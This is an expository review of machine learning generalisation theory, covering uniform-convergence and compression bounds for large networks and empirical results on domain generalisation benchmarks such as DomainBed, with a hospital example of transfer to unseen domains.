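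The bound alone also doesn't explain why pooled training does well on a new domain. The colour predictor has the same bound on the training mixture whether colour agrees with the label 95% of the time in the next domain or 10%, so the bound cannot explain why its error is 5% in one case and 90% in the other. It can help by showing that risk on the training mixture is low, but the rest of the explanation has to come from how the new domain relates to the old ones.

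*Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which more training data sometimes steadily lowered the error on unseen data and sometimes did not. When networks were trained on photographs from one collection and tested on another, the error kept falling as the training set grew. Other networks learned to tell birds from cats using upright images and images rotated by 60°. Their error on small unseen rotations also fell with more data, but on large ones it stayed high and did not fall steadily. The guarantee for the training mixture improves with sample size in all of these cases.

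### The appeal to varied data

A large and varied enough pool might make every future case an ordinary draw from the training mixture. Yang and colleagues prove a related result. They assume that the training distribution gives every input a positive probability, and that the true rule belongs to a finite class and is the same everywhere. Under these assumptions, for any given test distribution, some finite sample size ensures low error.

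That sample size can be enormous. Suppose that one in a million patients in the pool has a certain condition, but half of the patients at the fifth hospital do. It takes about three million pooled records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such patient. A predictor that is wrong about all patients with the condition adds only 0.0001 percentage points to its pooled error, too little to notice, but has an error of at least 50% at the fifth hospital.

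Some tasks have no largest input, so no finite dataset can include every case. Yang and colleagues give the example of models that learn to add five-digit numbers perfectly but fail on six-digit ones. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) requires the training domains together to include every value of the factors that cause the label, such as an animal's shape, but not every background. The learner must also identify those factors, which pooled training on the coloured digits fails to do.

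The coloured digits also show that coverage is not enough. Both colours occur with every digit in training, but the test error is still 90% because the relation between colour and label changes. The argument for varied data therefore holds only if the relation between input and label is also stable. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that this is often plausible when people label the images by looking at them, since similar annotators will label the same picture in the same way. It is less plausible when the label comes from elsewhere, such as when an X-ray is labelled with a biopsy result.

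If the relation does vary, the pool must include that variation. Zhang and colleagues derive a risk bound for new domains that are weighted mixtures of the training domains, and argue that no comparable bound holds outside that set. For the coloured digits, colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time in any such mixture, so predicting from colour gives an error of at most 20%. The test domain lies far outside this range. Adding it to the pool in equal proportion would lower the average agreement to 60%, and shape would then predict the label better than colour. The set of mixtures is narrow, since mixing upright images with images rotated by 60° never produces one rotated by 30°, although the networks did improve on small unseen rotations.

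Collecting more domains, rather than more kinds of record, has a similar problem. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025), which studies predictors that may return several labels at once, finds that the relevant VC dimension is infinite if the domains are unrestricted. Uniform convergence then cannot carry over from observed domains to new ones, however many domains are observed. Learning becomes possible if the domains are restricted, for example to Gaussian distributions that share a covariance structure up to scale.

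## Why these bounds also struggle with large networks on the training distribution

Suppose now that all m training records come from one hospital's patients, and that the model will only be used on more patients of the same kind. Uniform convergence usually still gives a vacuous bound for large neural networks, even though this is the setting that should suit it best.

### Networks that can fit random labels

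In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image networks on CIFAR-10 twice with the same training settings, once with the true labels and once with random labels. One network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is chance level for ten classes. Fitting the random labels took only moderately longer. A larger network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels across 1,000 categories.

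A class that can match random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, so the Rademacher bound exceeds 100% whatever the training error. Zhang and colleagues prove that a simple two-layer network with a little over 2m weights can produce every labelling of any m distinct points, so the VC dimension gives no better bound.

Better constants cannot fix this, because the classical bounds depend on the hypothesis class, the number of examples and sometimes the inputs, but not on the labels. They therefore give the same value whether the network is trained on true or random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test error was about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. The bound for the true labels must then also be at least that large, although the actual gap was 14 points.

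All of this is consistent with the theory. A guarantee that covers every distribution requires a finite VC dimension. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a network can do well on particular distributions without such a guarantee.

### Counting only the networks that training finds

Training on real data never produces most of the networks in the class, so many newer bounds exclude them. These bounds replace the number of weights with measures of the weights' size, such as how far they have moved from their random starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter checked whether such bounds track the actual error as the training set grows.

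In one experiment, five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer were trained on the MNIST digits until the correct digit's score exceeded every other score by at least 10 on 99% of the training images. As the number of training images m increased, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by about 63% and made the bounds at least 4.8 times as large.

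Both bounds contain the product of the five layers' norms, which grew roughly in proportion to m. They also contain the distance from the starting weights, measured relative to the layer norms, and are divided by √m. The distance itself grew at least as fast as m^0.4. If all five norms grew at the same rate, each grew as m^0.2. Combining these rates gives an exponent of 1 + (0.4 − 0.2) − 0.5 = 0.7 for the bounds, close to the measured rate.

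The networks in this experiment updated their weights after every image, and the bounds improved with larger batches. Bounds based on the number of weights do fall as m grows, but they start far too high. For this network and 60,000 images, a typical one is about 21, or 2,100%, ignoring constant factors.

### A data set that defeats two-sided bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter show that, for a linear classifier that learns an easy task almost perfectly, no description of the classifiers that training produces gives a small bound.

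Each input in their example has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise part has D coordinates, with D much larger than m, drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian independently of the label. Its squared length is about 32. The weights start at zero, and each training example adds y times its input to them. The final weights are therefore 2mu on the signal part and the sum of yᵢ × noiseᵢ on the noise part.

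The table gives the resulting scores, multiplied by the label so that a positive score means a correct answer.

| | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

A training example scores highly because the weights contain a copy of its noise. A new example's noise is nearly at right angles to the weights. If D is 1,000 times m, this noise's contribution to the score has a standard deviation of about 1, and the classifier gets only about 4 in 100,000 new examples wrong. Yet it misclassifies every example in S′, a copy of the training set S with the noise reversed. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ was exactly as likely to be drawn as S.

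A uniform bound that holds with probability 1 − δ may fail on a share δ of all possible training sets. On the remaining sets, it must hold for every classifier in the class. The smallest class we can use contains only the classifiers that training produces from those remaining sets. If δ is at most 1/4, at least half of all sets remain together with their reversed copies. Among them is a set S whose classifier has a tiny risk but gets every example in the reversed copy, S′, wrong. That classifier belongs to the class and S′ is one of the remaining sets, so the bound must be at least as large as the gap between the classifier's 100% error on S′ and its near-zero risk. The bound is therefore close to 1, even though every classifier in the class can have negligible risk.

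The gap that makes the bound useless is harmless, because the error on S′ overstates the risk. The argument would not apply to a bound that limited only how far training error can *understate* the risk. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that existing techniques control both directions and are hard to make purely one-sided.

They found the same effect in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified the entire new set, which was again as likely to be drawn as the original. They conjecture that large networks learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities around the training points. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) offers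 a related explanation, in which the noise that a network memorises ends up in directions that do not affect its test predictions.

Nagarajan and Kolter prove their result for specially built examples, and they allow that uniform convergence may still work when training includes an explicit penalty on large weights. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking the result as proof that any uniform bound over a fixed class must be vacuous in deep learning.

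### Replies that keep uniform convergence

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a stand-in for the trained predictor. For any stand-in g,

R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(f̂)].

Only the middle bracket needs a uniform-convergence bound. The stand-in can fit the training data less well than f̂, as long as the bound for its class is tighter.

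One of their examples uses strings of 0s and 1s whose label switches when every bit is flipped. The learned rule is wrong only on the flipped versions of its training strings, so its risk is negligible. But the flipped training set is as likely to be drawn as the original, and the rule gets nearly all of it wrong, so uniform convergence fails as before. To build the stand-in, they redraw the first k bits of each training string at random. This leaves the expected risk unchanged but removes most of the errors on the flipped set. With 1,000 strings of 100 bits and k = 20, their bound on the expected gap is about 1.4%. The method needs a suitable stand-in for each problem, and it has to bound the other two brackets by some means other than uniform convergence.

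In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) keep the trained predictor and restrict the class to predictors with zero training error and small weights. This removes the troublesome pairing because, when S′ is the training set, the class excludes any classifier that gets all of S′ wrong.

They study linear regression, where the label is a number, y = w*·x + noise, and the loss is the squared error. If the noise has variance σ², no predictor has a risk below σ². With more coordinates than examples, some weight vectors nevertheless fit every noisy label exactly, so their gap is at least σ² however large m is. What one can hope to show is that their risk approaches σ². For Gaussian inputs with average squared length T, Koehler and colleagues prove that every such weight vector of length at most B has a risk of at most about B²T/m. The shortest one has a length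 of at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(m/T), and substituting this for B gives

risk ≤ (σ + ‖w*‖ √(T/m))².

The right-hand side tends to σ² when m grows faster than ‖w*‖²T. The correction terms are small if the inputs vary in many more directions than there are examples. The constant matters because an extra factor of 2 would make the limit 2σ². So uniform convergence can explain why a model that fits noise perfectly still predicts well, at least for linear regression with Gaussian data. Nobody has extended the proof to the networks that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained.

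### Bounds from compression

Another family of bounds treats the predictors in a class unequally. Before seeing the data, the learner gives each predictor f a share π(f) of the allowed failure probability δ, with shares that sum to at most 1. Setting Hoeffding's exp(−2mε²) equal to δπ(f) and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every f at once,

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (ln(1/π(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

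Equal shares give the bound for finite classes. With unequal shares, the bound can stay tight even for a huge class if the predictor that training finds has a large share. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to learners that return a probability distribution over predictors. They replace ln(1/π(f)) with a measure of how far this distribution is from π.

A common choice is to give larger shares to predictors with shorter descriptions. If a file of C bits is enough to store f, then ln(1/π(f)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. To compute the resulting bound, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes training a model, measuring its training error and looking up its file size. With 100,000 records, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits has a risk at most 19 percentage points above its training error. A million weights stored at 16 bits each would allow a gap of over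 700 points, so the bound is informative only if the model compresses well.

Unlike the classical bounds, this one gives different values for true and random labels. A model that reproduces 100,000 random yes-or-no labels needs a file of about 100,000 bits, because random labels cannot be compressed. The bound is then 59%, which is consistent with the true risk of 50%.

For CIFAR-10, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the error of a network with millions of weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful bounds for language models, including models with more than 800 million weights. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports that those bounds held only for compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text. It obtained bounds for models with 70 billion weights by treating individual tokens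 (words or parts of words), rather than whole documents, as data points. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues derive bounds that tighten as models grow, provided that the training data grow in proportion.

The tightest recent results concern fine-tuning, where only the change to an existing model has to be compressed. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. In the most compact case, they encoded the change to a model with 8 billion weights in 80 bits. On a benchmark with about 300,000 examples, the compact method gave error bounds between 16.9% and 22.6%. A standard fine-tuning method needed at least 800,000 bits and its bounds were vacuous, although its test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points lower.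 Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, guarantee accuracies within 6–11% of those they measured on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Their compressed models kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Does compression explain generalisation?

Wilson thinks these bounds largely settle the question. On this view, networks generalise because they are flexible but favour simple solutions, and decades-old theorems already describe this. The random-label results would then be a problem only for VC dimension and Rademacher complexity.

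Nagarajan and Kolter had already objected that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples. In their linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with few weights and a good bound, but that bound does not apply to the original classifier. They suspect that compression succeeds elsewhere by removing the same kind of memorised noise. If so, we learn little about the original network from a bound for the compressed one.

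Another objection, from Sterkenburg and colleagues, is that a compression bound is small only if some short description fits the data, so its size depends on the learning problem as well as on the theorem. Wilson answers that real-world data and trained networks both tend towards simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this is a substantive assumption about the world, and that calling it Occam's razor does not justify it.

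Both sides accept that bounds over the whole class are vacuous for large networks and that compression bounds are valid. A hospital that wants a guarantee can rely on a small, valid bound without knowing why it is small. Compression seems incomplete as an explanation, though, because it doesn't explain why ordinary training finds compressible solutions. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased towards these solutions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of such measures, recommends using them as diagnostics for comparing models. That advice seems too cautious for the recent fine-tuning results but reasonable for networks trained from scratch without compression.

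### Better bounds still stop at the training distribution

Even a perfect bound of this kind would not guarantee low error at the fifth hospital. For the coloured digits, four bits are enough to store the rule that predicts from colour, so its compression bound is barely above its training error, yet the rule fails in the test domain. Preferring simpler rules does not help here, because the colour rule is as simple as the correct one.

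Lamb and colleagues say that their guarantees no longer hold if the chatbot, its instructions or the users' prompts change. Zhu and colleagues do give a bound for a different distribution, but it requires labelled data from that distribution. The bound then no longer depends on file size and reduces to Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor, which amounts to testing the finished model at the fifth hospital.

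Some guarantees for new domains treat each hospital as one draw from a population of hospitals and apply uniform convergence to the hospitals. If these guarantees depend on the capacity of the whole class, they have the same weakness that the random labels exposed, and the sample available to offset that capacity is four hospitals instead of 100,000 records.

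## How well pooled training does on unseen domains in experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues designed the coloured digits so that pooled training would fail on them. Most of the evidence on how often it fails on less contrived data comes from image collections that contain several known domains. Researchers train on all but one of the domains and measure accuracy on the one left out.

### The DomainBed comparison

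The standard benchmark is DomainBed, a package of data sets and test software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Its first version compared ERM with eight purpose-built methods on seven data sets. Several of these methods push a network towards features with the same distribution in every training domain. Others give more weight to the domains with the highest error, or blend images from different domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed alongside the coloured digits, is designed to find features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain.

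On each data set, all methods used the same type of network, and each domain served as the test domain in turn. For every method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of the training steps. They repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

The experimenter then has to choose one of the 20 models without looking at the test domain. DomainBed includes three selection rules. Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back examples from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains extra models, each with one training domain left out, tests each on that domain, and picks the hyperparameters with the highest average accuracy. Oracle selection uses labelled examples from the test domain, which the problem doesn't allow, but it indicates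 how much a better choice could improve accuracy.

ERM's average accuracy was 67.0% with training-domain validation, 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 68.9% with the oracle. The best other method under each rule reached 67.2%, 64.7% and 69.4%, so none beat ERM by a full point. The table gives the results for training-domain validation.

| Data set | Domains | ERM | Best of the other eight |
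|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | three levels of agreement between colour and label | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Rotated digits | six angles from 0° to 75° | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | four collections of photographs | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| PACS | photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| Terra Incognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 47.2% | 49.3% |
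| DomainNet | six image styles, 345 classes | 41.2% | 41.8% |

The last column favours the purpose-built methods because it reports the best of them for each row, chosen using the test results. ERM also beat the best previously published results on four of the data sets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was due to a larger network, random alterations of the training images and careful tuning, and they acknowledge that other methods might also benefit from these changes. The 2021 version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* extends the comparison to fourteen algorithms.

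The 52% for the coloured digits is an average over three test domains with very different results. In one domain, colour matches the label only 10% of the time. If that domain is used for training, colour matches the label in at most half of the pooled data, so the best predictor uses shape and is right about 75% of the time in the test domain. If it is the test domain, as in the earlier example, the predictor is right only 10% of the time. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53, close to the measured 52%.

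With training-domain validation, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0% here. With oracle selection, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM only 58.5%. Some of the IRM models must therefore have relied mostly on shape, but training-domain validation did not select them, presumably because relying on colour gives higher accuracy in the training domains. This is one reason Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method without a selection rule as incomplete.

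An extra training domain can help more than a different method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth domain to the coloured digits. When colour agreed with the label 20% of the time in the added domain, worst-domain accuracy came close to typical accuracy. When colour agreed 70% of the time, a large gap remained. This matches the earlier calculation. With the 10% domain held out, adding the 20% domain lowers colour's average agreement in the pool to 63%, so shape predicts the label better than colour does, while adding the 70% domain leaves the average at 80%.

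### A tie with other methods can still be a poor result

DomainBed ranks methods against each other, so it cannot show that any of them does well. An accuracy of 47% on unseen wildlife cameras would be useless for many purposes. To judge how good a result is, we need to know how accurate a model could be with training data from the test domain. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, using a more recent network. On Terra Incognita, ERM had an accuracy of 39.0%, against 92.4% for a model whose training data included all the cameras. On PACS the figures were 85.2% and 97.2%. Models can therefore classify most of these images correctly, and most of ERM's errors on the wildlife data come from the change of camera.

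This gap does not prove that a better method exists, because the model with data from every camera has information that no domain generalisation method receives. The data from the three training cameras may not contain enough information to do better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether ERM is the best possible method or just as bad as every alternative. They also question some of the tasks, because anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few.

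On the rotated digits, ERM's accuracy depended on the test domain. It was about 99% when the held-out angle lay between the training angles, but fell to 95.6% at 0° and 96.7% at 75°, where the model had to extrapolate.

### Later comparisons

Newer studies still find that changing the training objective rarely helps much. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tests methods for recognising people's activities from phone sensors. No alternative objective significantly beat ERM overall, and several did significantly worse in one of the two test settings. The strongest competitor was ERM++, a version of ERM with extra tuning, but its 0.8-point lead in that setting was not significant. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a finding by ERM++'s developers that their method outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. The same paper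 identifies a regime in which pooled training is provably suboptimal and a learner that uses domain information does strictly better.

Some published gains shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists a published accuracy of 56.4% on Terra Incognita for a method called IB-ERM, about ten points above the benchmark figure for ERM. In the paper's own runs of both methods, IB-ERM reached 50.3% and ERM 49.0%. On Office-Home, IB-ERM was 1.5 points behind ERM.

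Other gains look real, most clearly those of SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten methods on three pretrained networks. SWAD came first on all three, beating ERM by 3.3, 3.3 and 2.0 points. SWAD still minimises the average loss on the pool, so it is more an improvement to pooled training than an alternative to it.

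The evidence is also more favourable to purpose-built methods when the inputs combine several types of data, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks to recognise actions, diagnose faults in motors and judge the sentiment of speech. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which seems to understate their results. In all ten comparisons with several training domains, a method called MOOSA had higher average accuracy than ERM, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. The largest gain was in fault diagnosis, where ERM reached 69.9%, MOOSA 78.2% and a model trained on the test domain 99.9%.

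MOOSA gives the network extra exercises, such as reconstructing one type of input from another, so its advantage may come from combining the inputs better rather than from handling new domains. Success on one task also did not reliably predict success on another. MBCD had the best average on the kitchen videos for two of the four input combinations but scored below ERM on the motors.

Large pretrained models change the ranking too. Teterwak and colleagues started from a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Averaged over the five DomainBed data sets other than the digits, ERM reached 65.5% accuracy. The best purpose-built method, CLIPood, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state, reached 78.1%. CORAL, which makes features similar across training domains, reached 65.0%.

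However, the pretrained model scored 71.5% without further training, so ERM made it worse. Teterwak and colleagues used the hyperparameters that each method's developers recommend instead of tuning them, so ERM might have closed some of the gap with training that changed the pretrained weights less. DomainBed had shown that a weak baseline can easily make other methods look good.

### Predicting which pooled models do well

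Some models trained by ERM do much better on a new domain than others trained on the same domains. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) asked what distinguishes them. They trained about 12,000 ERM models on the rotated digits, VLCS and PACS, with 100 random hyperparameter settings for each choice of training domains. They ranked the models by various measurements and compared each ranking with the ranking by error on the test domain, using rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

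Plain error on held-back data from the training domains predicted error on unseen domains well, with a correlation of 0.71. Adding a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the training domain's inputs from the new domain's lowered the correlation to about 0.15 at best. The measure comes from domain-adaptation theory, which bounds the error on a new domain by the sum of the training-domain error, this measure, and a term for how well a single predictor could do on both domains. Vedantam and colleagues left out the last term when they tested the theory's practical value, because it requires labels from the new domain.

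The bound was still correct. Its third term was small, as the theory assumes, but its measure of difference between domains was large even for models that did well. For example, scans of children and adults may be easy to tell apart by size, while the same shadow on the lung indicates disease in both. The domains then differ greatly by the theory's measure, yet a model that relies on the shadow makes no extra errors on children.

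Vedantam and colleagues also tried measurements that have no theorem behind them. All of the following use unlabelled inputs from the test domain:

| Measurement | Alone | With training-domain error, one formula for all domains | With training-domain error, a separate formula for each set of domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy: how unsure the model is about test inputs | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
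| Fisher information: whether the outputs depend on the same directions in the weights for training and test inputs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (Gaussian version): distance between the two domains' feature distributions | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

These measures beat the theory-based ones, and the paper describes them as good predictors. However, only predictive entropy beat the 0.71 of training-domain error alone, and only because of the rotated digits. On VLCS and PACS, training-domain error was the better predictor. The strong results in the last column rely on a separate formula for each combination of domains, which nobody could fit for a new hospital because it requires known test errors from that combination.

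This design can show which measurements correlate with low error, but it can't establish that lowering any of them would reduce error. It also covers only ERM and a few network types. The main lesson for theory is that a valid bound may give very little information about which of two models will do better.

### Stronger regularisation for unseen domains

Another possible explanation is overfitting to the training domains. Regularisation limits overfitting by penalising complex predictors, for example those with large weights. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) derived a bound which suggests that a model for new domains should be simpler than a model for new examples from the training domains. The paper tested this prediction on linear classifiers, where a single number controls the strength of the penalty. In most experiments, the inputs were features from a fixed pretrained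 network.

On all six data sets, the best setting for an unseen domain used stronger regularisation than the best setting for the training domains. The best strength was similar for the worst held-out domain and the average one. These comparisons used the test results to find the best setting, so they don't show how to find it without those results.

Li and colleagues therefore compared two practical ways to choose the strength. The first checks accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains, and the second checks it on an entire held-out training domain. The second way gave better accuracy in eight of 11 comparisons and was at most 0.2 points behind in the other three. The largest gain was on Terra Incognita, where accuracy rose from 38.8% to 45.4%.

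DomainBed had found the opposite, that selecting models on a held-out domain lowered ERM's average accuracy by about three points. Li and colleagues blame noisy tuning, since 20 random trials cover little of a neural network's hyperparameter space. The choice of data sets seems to matter more. On the coloured digits, which Li and colleagues did not use, this selection method cut ERM's accuracy from 52.0% to 34.2%. Without that data set, it lowers ERM's DomainBed average by only 0.8 points, from 69.5% to 68.7%.

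The result on the coloured digits was probably poor because holding out one of the two training domains left only one to learn from. If colour has opposite meanings in the two domains, a model that learns either one well does badly on the other, so validation on the held-out domain favours models that have learned little. A held-out domain is a useful guide only if it resembles the future domains and the remaining domains are enough to learn from.

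Li and colleagues also argue that complexity explains why the purpose-built methods perform so unevenly. They trained small networks with eight DomainBed methods, including ERM, and measured each network's complexity from its weights. Accuracy on unseen domains varied with complexity similarly across all eight. Stopping ERM at different points in training produced a similar range of complexity and accuracy. These results support the view that many methods act as indirect regularisation, but the experiment used only five hyperparameter settings per method, so it cannot rule out smaller effects specific to each method.

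### Accuracy on the line

The 0.71 correlation that Vedantam and colleagues found is one example of a wider pattern. Across many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the training distribution tend to be more accurate on a shifted one. Miller and colleagues drew attention to this pattern in 2021. It is known as accuracy on the line because the models fall near a line when one accuracy is plotted against the other. Where the pattern holds, pooled training has an advantage because it directly targets accuracy on the training mixture. Accuracy can still be much lower on the shifted distribution, and a pattern observed in a set of tested models doesn't guarantee anything about the next domain.

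Many researchers take the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious features are rare in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) propose instead that the benchmarks fail to test for such features. They derive conditions under which a change of domain reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that a strong positive correlation should not appear when these conditions hold.

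On the coloured digits, for example, a model that predicts from colour has higher training accuracy than one that predicts from shape. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the test domain, the colour model also has higher test accuracy, so the benchmark ranks it above the shape model even though it relies on a spurious feature. If colour agrees only 10% of the time, the colour model has lower test accuracy than the shape model.

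The later abstract of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* reports that most of the leading data sets still show accuracy on the line. The audit covered data sets from DomainBed and another collection, WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The article also describes a medical case in which the missing test matters. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so it could miss patients who have not yet been treated.

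This criticism limits what DomainBed's ties can show, because a method that removes spurious features has no advantage on a benchmark where no spurious feature changes harmfully, and its failure to beat ERM there is not evidence against it. But such a benchmark is misspecified only as a test of methods that remove spurious features. If most real changes of hospital or camera are equally mild, its results correctly indicate that pooled training is a sensible default. The absence of the correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is a good test, since its results may, for example, be mostly noise.

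A high overall correlation between accuracy on the training domains and accuracy on an unseen domain can also hide groups of examples for which the correlation reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of common benchmarks for groups on which models with higher training-domain accuracy tended to do worse. These groups sometimes made up over half of the test set. A search through enough subsets will find some reversals by chance, so it matters that the groups were often large and that their members shared recognisable features. At a new hospital, models that were more accurate on the old hospitals' data could do better on average but worse on an identifiable group of patients.

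### What pretraining contributes

Nearly all of these image experiments begin with a pretrained network, so pretraining may have included images from the test domain even though the later training did not. To examine this, Yu and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared ordinary ERM, which adjusts every layer, with a version that keeps the pretrained features and adjusts only the last layer.

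On Office-Home, adjusting only the last layer gave higher accuracy than adjusting every layer, at 67.9% against 65.5%. On PACS, the two methods were about equal for photographs, at 97.7% and 97.4%. For sketches, which look least like ImageNet, adjusting only the last layer gave 45.9% and adjusting every layer gave 77.1%. Most of the accuracy on domains that resemble ImageNet therefore seems to come from pretraining, while for sketches the network learned a great deal from the training domains.

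Yu and colleagues call this a leak of test information and recommend pretraining without labels. With that pretraining, the last-layer version no longer won. They also discuss how adjusting every layer can damage features that were already good, which may explain part of the effect. In their new rankings, one method rose from seventh to second and another fell from third to eighth. But with the most modern of the three networks, second and seventh place were only 0.4 points apart, so many of these changes could be noise.

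Teterwak and colleagues first tested whether a model does better on test images that closely resemble something in CLIP's pretraining data, and found only a weak relation. A much better predictor was how closely the pretrained model already associated an image with the name of its correct class. They scored the test images on this association and removed those with very low scores, which often had wrong labels, and those with very high scores, which often contained the class name as text. They then split the remaining images into a well-aligned and a poorly aligned group.

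| | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Model with training data from every domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what models learned in pretraining. The table supports this only in part. Poorly aligned images are harder for every model. Even the model trained on all the domains loses 15 points on them, while CLIPood loses 28, so a little over half of CLIPood's drop may reflect harder images rather than gaps in pretraining. The gap between the two models still grows from 6 points to 19. But CLIPood also beats the untouched pretrained model by 9 points on the poorly aligned images, so its training on the other domains helped there.

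Pretraining also makes theorems about n training domains harder to apply. If a model is pretrained on 400 million captioned images and then trained on three artistic styles, its training data include far more than three kinds of image, and a bound with n = 3 doesn't account for most of them. We cannot simply replace 3 with a larger number, because the pretraining images are not sorted into domains, and an unusual type of hospital scan may be missing from them altogether.

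## Guarantees on average, when domains are themselves a random sample

The error rates at four hospitals are evidence about the error rate at a fifth if all five hospitals are independent draws from the same population. The argument for generalising from sampled patients to new patients then also applies to generalising from sampled hospitals to new ones. Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott introduced this model in 2011, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. Li and colleagues note that most of the theory of domain generalisation has followed it since.

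Sampling first draws n hospitals from the meta-distribution Q and then m patients from each. The target is the transfer risk, R_Q(f).

### Hospitals as the sampled unit

Take a predictor f that somebody fixed in advance, and note its error rate on the m patients from each training hospital. This gives n numbers between 0 and 1. They are independent, because the hospitals are. Each has an expected value of R_Q(f), since a hospital's observed error averages out to its risk, and the risks of randomly drawn hospitals average out to the transfer risk. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to the n hospitals just as it applied to the N records. With the union bound, it shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every f in a finite class F satisfies

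|R̂(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ √( ln(2|F|/δ) / (2n) ).

At 95% confidence, the gap for a single predictor is 0.68 with four hospitals and 0.068 with 400. For a class of a million predictors, it is 1.48 with four hospitals, which is vacuous, and 0.15 with 400. Reducing the gap for this class to 0.05 takes about 3,500 hospitals.

The pooled argument gave no guarantee for the fifth hospital because the expected training error was the average risk at four fixed hospitals. Here the hospitals are themselves drawn at random, so the expected training error is the transfer risk.

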